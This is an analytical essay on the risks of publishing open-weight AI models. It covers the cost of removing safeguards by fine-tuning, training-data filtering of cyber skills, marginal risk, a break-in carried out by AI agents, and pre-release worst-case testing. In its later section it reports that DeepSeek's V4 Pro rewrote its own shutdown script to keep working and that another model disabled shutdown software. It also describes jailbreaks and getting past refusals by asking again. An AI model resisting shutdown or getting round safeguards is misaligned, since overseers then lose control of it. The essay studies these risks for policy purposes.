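An H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the attack in about nine hours, for around $20. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. A tenfold improvement over earlier defences is a scientific advance, but here it raises the computing cost of an attack from a couple of dollars to around $20.

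Data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than the fairly harmless biology in WMDP. But nobody has yet measured how much of it an attacker would need, so the cost of data is the most important unknown in judging whether filtering can stop a serious attacker.

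The attacker's skill also matters, especially for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the direct risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Since any of these attackers can share an altered copy, removing a safeguard has to take more resources than the best-resourced of them would spend.

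### How long a higher cost lasts

Any cost barrier weakens as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. Suppose that tampering with a model would cost $10,000 without a particular safeguard and $100,000 with it, and that these costs halve every year. The numbers are invented, but they make the effect easy to see. After t years, the cost of tampering with the protected model is:

$100,000 / 2^t

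The cost falls to $10,000 when 2^t = 10, which gives t = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years. The delay depends only on the factor by which the safeguard multiplies the cost, not on the starting price.

| Increase in the attacker's cost | Delay if costs halve every year |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 year |
| 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years |

A delay of 3.3 years could be very useful if governments and companies use the time to improve defences, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Tenfold protection is worth much less if the original cost was trivial, because raising an attacker's cost from $2 to $20 delays almost nobody.

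The computing, data and skill needed to remove a safeguard may become easier to obtain at different rates. The price of computing drops fairly steadily, but expert-written data may stay expensive until AI models can produce it. The need for human skill may fall fastest, since AI agents can already do much of the engineering involved in fine-tuning. The delay a safeguard provides could also end early if another developer publishes a model of similar ability without it, because attackers could use that model instead of tampering with the protected one.

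### Hardware and encryption

A developer could use hardware locking or homomorphic encryption to keep users from holding a usable copy of the weights, instead of making retraining expensive. An attacker would have to break the secure hardware or the encryption before fine-tuning the model.

Casper and colleagues expect both schemes to be useful at best in niche applications because of their practical limits. The schemes may be more practical as temporary arrangements while a developer studies a model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

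### Whether filtering suits cyber skills

The filtering study dealt with biology, which most users never ask about. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work. A programmer finding and fixing a security flaw needs much of the same knowledge as someone exploiting it, and a model learns a good deal of that knowledge from ordinary code. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

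Several Chinese companies tried it in the autumn of 2026, after China's government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. The table shows what each company reported removing.

| Model | Release | What the company removed | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Cyber-related text and training tasks | Promised by 4 November |
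| Tencent's Hy4 | November 2026 | Exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Open |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Data for offensive tasks | Closed |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro provides the only clear measurement of how much such restrictions reduce a model's hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, it scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it still succeeded at about four in five. It also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already capable at hacking. CAISI had given Kimi K3 32% on a different test, ExploitBench, and found it stronger than GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026.

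Moonshot's method was also much less thorough than that of O'Brien and colleagues. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from the model's size that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber material from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and from reinforcement learning. If Maier is right, K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training, and the restrictions may only have limited how much it improved after that.

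Moonshot also compared the two versions without first trying to restore the missing skill. Restoring it might be easier than in biology because the model keeps its general programming ability and a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test program has worked. An attacker may therefore need less expert-written data.

Tencent filtered its training data more selectively, limiting Hy4's cybersecurity training to "defensive" material, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It removed material on penetration testing and reverse engineering, but defenders use both. In penetration testing, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions, helps defenders analyse malware. Removing this material probably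 made Hy4 less useful to some of the people who protect computer systems.

When filtering data for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba kept material on detecting, confirming and repairing flaws. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026) reports that the company's own experts found better defensive ability and stronger protection against offensive use. However, Alibaba published the weights of earlier flagship Qwen models but not those of Qwen4-Max, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot test whether the protection from filtering would survive tampering.

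Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive training material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). This view is reasonable if the aim is to make a model somewhat less useful to ordinary attackers. Moonshot's results give little reason to expect more, since its restricted model still outperformed the one it replaced.

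A developer can also reduce the harm from a model's hacking ability without reducing the ability itself. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tampering with the downloaded model cannot undo any repairs those organisations have already made.

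## Whether publishing weights adds risk

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that some users will remove its safeguards. How much risk this adds depends partly on what those users could have done without the model. If the model only explains things that anyone can find in a textbook or get from an older open-weight model, publishing it adds little risk, even with the safeguards removed.

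Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea into the debate about open weights in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. As a formula:

marginal risk = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without it]

E stands for expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible amount of harm by its probability and adding the results. Both terms describe a world that already has search engines, other AI models and defences.

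Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year succeed at a certain fraud using existing tools and take $10,000 each. A new model raises that number to 120. Losses go from $1 million to $1.2 million, so the marginal risk is $200,000 a year. But if banks can use the same model to stop 30 of those 120 frauds, losses fall to $900,000 and the release has reduced harm.

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who warns about a release to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show what risk the model adds. They concluded in 2024 that research was not yet good enough to do this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

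### The case for publishing

In July 2026 a group of technology companies defended open weights in an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 76 signatories within three days, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the US government was then considering action against open models. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open-weight models, so they also had a commercial reason to sign.

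Some of the claimed benefits of open weights are easy to confirm. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers sends no confidential data to the developer. It also keeps a model that nobody else can change or withdraw, so a suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 would not interrupt its work. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that only an open-weight model can really belong to its user.

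Publishing weights also benefits researchers. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to weights. The comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 depended on this access too.

There is also evidence that open models push prices down. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 has fallen from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens over the past three years. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla credits much of this fall to open models, especially Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models in 2024. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called Mozilla's report partly advocacy. Better chips and training methods would presumably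 have lowered prices somewhat anyway.

The signatories' argument that open weights allow outside inspection is weaker. They compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can examine and repair. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line, so outsiders have to find flaws by testing. A repair also does not reach the copies people already have. Outsiders with the weights can still run tests that the developer never thought of or preferred not to publish.

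### Defence and the Hugging Face break-in

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Eight days before the letter, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed an incident that supports this argument.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an automated attack that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the site's computers. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct what had happened, the company first tried using leading closed AI models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

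Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, so no open-weight release had caused the incident.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when closed models will not. It is less clear that defenders need every strong model to be public. A closed provider could exempt verified investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask organisations to register before using their models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, registration would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house, and it has to be in place before an attack begins. Hugging Face, which signed the letter and depends on open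 models for its business, adds that its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises having a capable model tested and ready in advance.

### The case against publishing

Even the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, argues that plans for preventing AI disasters mostly rely on trained refusals, monitoring and denying dangerous people access, all of which assume that such people do not have the weights. The essay describes open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not oppose open models in general.

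Recent tests of open-weight models found few obstacles to misuse, even before anyone had tampered with the models. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks from AISI, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

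Opus 4.7's refusals seem to have worked in SaferAI's test, but similar safeguards hindered Hugging Face. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some defenders. Publishing the weights lets both groups avoid the filter, so whether publication is beneficial overall depends on which group gains more.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, because a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot change its defences that fast, so developers should not publish dangerous capabilities.

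Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also disagreed with this part of the letter. In a reply published by Anthropic, he wrote that open weights may be as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gave biology as the main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well.

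In computer security the balance is less one-sided, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it and send the repair to everyone. But users receive the repair after a delay, during which attackers can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a test of this in October 2026. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A model that helps Mozilla find flaws can therefore also help criminals exploit them, unless Mozilla shortens the delay.

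Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei pointed out that this would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and separate restrictions on chip exports and large-scale distillation. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain commercially from restrictions on open ones, but Amodei rejected the restriction that would have protected it most directly.

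### How far open models trail closed ones

The letter followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company first offered the model through its own service and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. The model also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text, while costing 40% less.

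Kimi K3 did not do as well at hacking. In a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it attempted a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, those American models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

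An open-weight model that trails a widely available closed model may add less risk than it seems to. The lag also gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before a model of similar ability becomes available without safeguards.

Researchers usually measure how far open models are behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many general tests. Mozilla used the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI (2026) ran its own evaluations on DeepSeek V4 Pro and later on GLM-5.2.

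| Source | Ability measured | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI (2026) | General, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
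| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

AISI found that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking for hacking, as critics of open weights often say. It had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The trend in general ability is less clear. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is about half of R1's, but only a week shorter than Llama's.

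All these estimates compare publicly available models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time. Open models may also do better on tests than in practice. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected this was true of Kimi K3 and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

A gap in months can also hide a growing difference in ability when progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, open models can then handle tasks about 57% as long:

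2^(−4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 0.57

If the doubling took only three months, the same 4.4-month lag would leave open-weight models at about 36% of the level of the best closed models. Defenders with the best closed models would then have a bigger advantage while the lag lasted.

Few people can run the strongest open models themselves. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in Mozilla's report uses 64 or more processors. For someone with one graphics processor, the gap is much wider than four months, though a rich criminal group or a government could rent the hardware. Price is less of an obstacle when a hosting company runs the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but its lower price may make up for that, since an attacker could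 run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the lead of closed models over open ones to matter most. In an exchange reproduced in the February 2026 essay, he suggests that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, far more powerful closed models would probably find and stop them. The essay's author replies that this would need global surveillance, which no country could set up alone in a few months. The reply seems right about the near future, when fixing vulnerable systems is a more realistic use of the months that lead provides than monitoring everyone who runs a model.

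### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on what is already available, and every release adds to that. Suppose each new model raises the expected harm by 5% over what existed just before it. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. If H₀ is the expected harm at the start, the harm after ten releases is:

H₀ × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × H₀

If ten open-weight releases each raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%. After twenty such releases, it would have risen by 165%. A rule that allows any release adding less than 10% would allow all of them.

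One answer is that the developer of the tenth model cannot recall the other nine, so it should consider what its own release would change. This is correct about models that are already out, but developers can easily stretch the argument to cover models that do not exist yet. Transformer describes the resulting temptation to release another dangerous model because such models will exist anyway. Two companies with similar unpublished models could each justify publishing by pointing to the other.

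Even a well-founded expectation of this kind does not reduce the marginal risk to zero. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, and a 20% chance that nobody will do so that year. A developer that withholds its own model prevents all of the first year's added harm in the second case and a quarter of it in the first:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

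It would prevent 40% of the harm, assuming the harm is spread evenly over the year. A developer could still decide that the benefits of publishing are worth more.

A government can choose a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before R1 came out in January 2025, and limit the total increase in risk since then. This suits a body that makes rules for all developers, because it can affect every release. It suits a single developer less well, since a company that publishes a model after ten others would be held responsible for harm those ten had already made possible. A regulator needs to measure both the total increase and the increase from each release.

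Defenders of open weights can also object that the 63% figure leaves out improvements in defence. If repairs between releases cut the remaining harm by 5% each time, each cycle multiplies the harm by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and after ten cycles it is about 2.5% lower than at the start. This could happen in computer security, where repairs spread quickly. It seems less likely for pandemics if Amodei is right about how slowly vaccines arrive.

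Successive open-weight releases need not add equal amounts of risk. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI mention only closed models as having done that before. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real network. Still, going from never finishing to sometimes finishing may matter more to an attacker than the average gain of six steps suggests, and a developer that reports only average improvement could miss this.

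People also disagree about whether the baseline should include closed models. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 compares each new model with the strongest existing open and closed ones. Treating a closed model as freely available understates the risk of a release, because its provider can refuse requests, monitor use and ban users. As Papadatos puts it, "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Leaving closed models out would overstate the risk, since attackers do get past their safeguards. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fair baseline would count only the help that a determined person can actually get from a closed model despite its safeguards.

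### What is known about actual misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights comes from image generators. People used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images, including images of children. Reputable closed services try to block such requests, so the open release very probably added to the harm.

Far fewer cases of harm have been documented for language models. According to Transformer, in December 2025 there were few known concrete cases of someone using a DeepSeek model to cause serious harm, although there had been reports of cyberattacks. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described a worry about future misuse, that hackers would remove the model's safety controls and adapt it.

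Plenty of evidence shows that people want models without safeguards. A search for one popular kind of altered model on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 results in October 2026, according to CBS News, and some of the applications that 10a Labs found were plainly built for crime. But the existence of a fraud tool doesn't mean that anyone has used it successfully, and some of these programs may have had hardly any users.

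In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through Hugging Face's API. The model wrote commands for collecting information and files from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained the requests and contacted a public service. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, this would have been harder.

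LAMEHUG also shows that a confirmed case of misuse is not by itself evidence of marginal risk. The commands were simple, and a group as experienced as APT28 could have written them without AI. Showing that publishing Qwen added harm would require evidence that the group achieved more with the model than it would have with another tool.

Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. After its own break-in, Hugging Face had records of thousands of the attacker's actions but could not initially tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI was later able to identify the models as its own. If the attacker had used a privately run copy of R1, DeepSeek would have had no usage records to check.

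Published cases give a distorted picture of misuse. API providers can search their records and report what they find, as Anthropic does, so the public learns a good deal about the misuse of closed models. For open-weight models, nobody knows what share of serious cases investigators detect. If they knew of five, the total would be about ten if they detect half of all cases, but about 500 if they detect one in a hundred.

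People would notice a large epidemic or a long power cut whichever model had helped to cause it, although its connection to AI might stay hidden. No such event has been traced to an open-weight model, which is some evidence that the models released so far have not made catastrophes easy. It is much weaker evidence about fraud, malware or failed attempts, which can go unnoticed. It is also weak evidence about stronger models. The publication Transformer thought DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be truly dangerous, and several later open-weight models are considerably better at hacking.

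## Testing a model before release and deciding whether to publish it

Past misuse is a poor guide to what people could do with a new model that is better at hacking or biology than anything already published. The developer has to find this out by testing the model before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### Three ways to test the same model

A service test covers the model together with its filters, as customers use it on a website or through an API. A bare-weights test covers the model alone, as a person would run it straight after downloading it. In a worst-case test, the testers first try to make the model as harmful as they can, usually by hostile fine-tuning, or training it to stop refusing and to get better at the dangerous task.

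These tests can give very different results. When DeepSeek put jailbroken questions to R1, the model gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time in the service test and 85.9% of the time in the bare-weights test. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 did not include a worst-case test.

Service tests and bare-weights tests both measure a combination of a model's ability and its willingness to help. Suppose a model knows enough to answer 60 of 100 hard questions about growing a pathogen. It refuses 80 of the 100, whether or not it knows the answer, and a filter blocks half of the remaining answers.

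| What the testers examine | Questions answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model with its filter | 10 | 6 |
| Bare weights | 20 | 12 |
| Weights after training that removes refusals | 100 | 60 |
| Weights after further training in biology | 100 | 70 |

A determined person with the weights can reach the result in the bottom row, because removing refusals takes few resources and the rest takes only data and effort. A developer that had seen only the result of 6 or 12 would badly underestimate what it was about to publish.

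Tests of a model's unmodified weights are still useful to people who plan to run the model as published. For example, a company that lets an agent read its email needs to know how easily the model follows instructions hidden in a message. Outsiders can also run these tests without the developer's help, as the US government's CAISI did with R1 in 2025. But unless the developer gives them early access, they can't start until the weights are public.

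### Why a worst-case test gives only a lower bound

Let a stand for one way of attacking a model, and U(a) for the model's score on a dangerous task after that attack. The developer would like to know W, the highest score that anyone will ever reach. Its testers can try only some collection of attacks, T, and record the best result:

max U(a) over all a in T ≤ W

The left side cannot exceed W, apart from random error in the scores, because the testers' own attacks are among those that somebody could carry out. It can easily be lower than W, because testers have weeks or months, while other people can work on published weights for years, with cheaper computing, better data and training methods invented after the test. They can also improve the model without changing the weights by connecting it to better software, such as a program that lets it search the web, run code and try again after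 a mistake.

Suppose testers get a model to score 60 on a test, and the company considers 80 dangerous. If better methods add 10 points a year, people will get the published model to 80 after two years. An API provider could repeat the test every year and withdraw the model at 75. A company that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so its safety margin at release has to cover all later improvements in methods.

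The bound applies to the model's ability, but harm also depends on other things. Someone who gets good answers about a pathogen still needs materials, a laboratory and practice. Testers at an AI company are also more skilled than most people who alter models, so their result may overstate what an ordinary user would get from the model. It may also understate what the best-equipped group could get.

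### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-known published example is the worst-case test OpenAI ran before it released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in two risk areas, biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach the level its safety framework calls High. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also wanted to know whether the altered model could do much more than the open-weight models already available.

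The researchers addressed the first question by comparing the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. The altered gpt-oss did worse. They addressed the second by comparing it with existing open-weight models, including R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier in either area. According to OpenAI's model card, on most of the biology tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the altered gpt-oss without being altered itself. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

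The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious, because it tends to exaggerate the risk that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with an unaltered R1, but an attacker could fine-tune R1 too. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier rating of o3. If OpenAI underestimated the danger of o3, a model slightly weaker than o3 could also be more dangerous than the company believed.

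OpenAI itself designed the attack, chose the tests, defined the High level and decided whether to publish the model. A developer that wants to publish has little reason to attack its model as hard as possible, since a weak attack gives a low score, which favours release. Outside readers can't easily tell whether a low score came from a safe model or a weak attack.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to review its method for attacking the model. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The experts reviewed a draft and asked questions about it, which is a much weaker check than running the attack themselves, and they had no power to stop the release. But OpenAI had better training systems and more experience than almost any attacker, so its attempt was probably stronger than most that followed. Since the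 weights are public, other researchers can repeat the attack and show whether OpenAI missed something, though too late to change the release decision.

The test was also narrow in scope. OpenAI's framework at the time also tracked whether a model could speed up AI research, but the company checked gpt-oss for this only in its unaltered form. The study did not cover manipulation of people or loss of human control, both of which now appear in DeepSeek's policy.

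### What Chinese developers have published

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1%) had results available at or before launch.

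SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was specific and tied to a named model. Tests of harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities qualified, but a general statement that a company had trained or tested a model for safety did not. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures that were too vague to count.

The percentage is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. DeepSeek released eight models on the day it published R1, so by this method a safety result for R1 alone would count as one in eight. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the figures to rank the companies by safety, because the companies name and divide their releases differently. It gave no comparable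 figure for American companies, although the largest have published safety reports with some of their major models.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had published a frontier text model together with tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how many small models a company releases. The lack of such tests is the more serious gap when deciding whether to publish weights.

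A company may test a model and keep the results private. DeepSeek has said publicly that it evaluates its models' safety and attacks them to find weaknesses, but the documents it released with V3.2 in December 2025 did not mention any safety tests before release. The publication Transformer pointed out that outsiders could not know whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or withheld the results, and said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible.

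Even a company that wants to disclose more may find it difficult. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, cites Z.AI, which published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The list later disappeared from the company's site, which now directs future findings to state databases. Chinese rules control how companies disclose such flaws, but they don't explain why a company would withhold how often its model refuses to help with a weapon.

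Practice began to change in the autumn of 2026. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek also paid for an outside test, but of a model it had already published.

### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published its assessment of the model in the last week of November. According to the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026), DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee agreed in advance but did not review, revise or veto the findings. That gave Concordia more independence than OpenAI's reviewers had. But the test came more than three months after the weights were released, so it could not influence DeepSeek's decision to publish them.

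Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, with and without added filters, in five areas: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It also tested an earlier V4 Pro from April, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most widely reported result concerns a shutdown script, a small program that would switch the model off once it had finished a task. The model could find and edit this script while it worked. It rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one case the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

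Faisal notes that the public summary does not give the number of cases behind these percentages. If there were 25, the difference between 40% and 12% would be ten runs against three. The model also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test in 80% of the runs without filters. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats the situation as a puzzle, so the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than measured.

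A separate test suggests that instructions strongly affect whether a model allows itself to be shut down. Fangcun AI tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without funding from DeepSeek. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun attributed the behaviour to a drive to finish the job. People who run these models as agents and know about the problem could apparently prevent most of it by adding one sentence to the instructions.

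Concordia's results on jailbreaks matter more for the decision to publish weights. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Filters raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the weights get none of that improvement.

Concordia did not alter the weights, so its work combined a service test with something close to a bare-weights test and did not measure how V4 Pro behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Concordia could have measured this, since anyone can download V4 Pro and train it.

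The firm concluded that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It also found that the model scored above human baselines on some biology tests and might help with some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. It covers four areas:

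- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale;
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves.

DeepSeek will now approve a model for its website and API separately from approving the weights for download. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from February 2026, had recommended this kind of graded release instead of a simple choice between open and closed. Because downloaded models come without DeepSeek's filters, the company will also require every model it intends to publish to be tested without them in all four areas before release (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

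In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled services, and uses the comparison to place the new model in one of three tiers. The tier definitions below follow Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
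|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, a written internal record, and committee approval |

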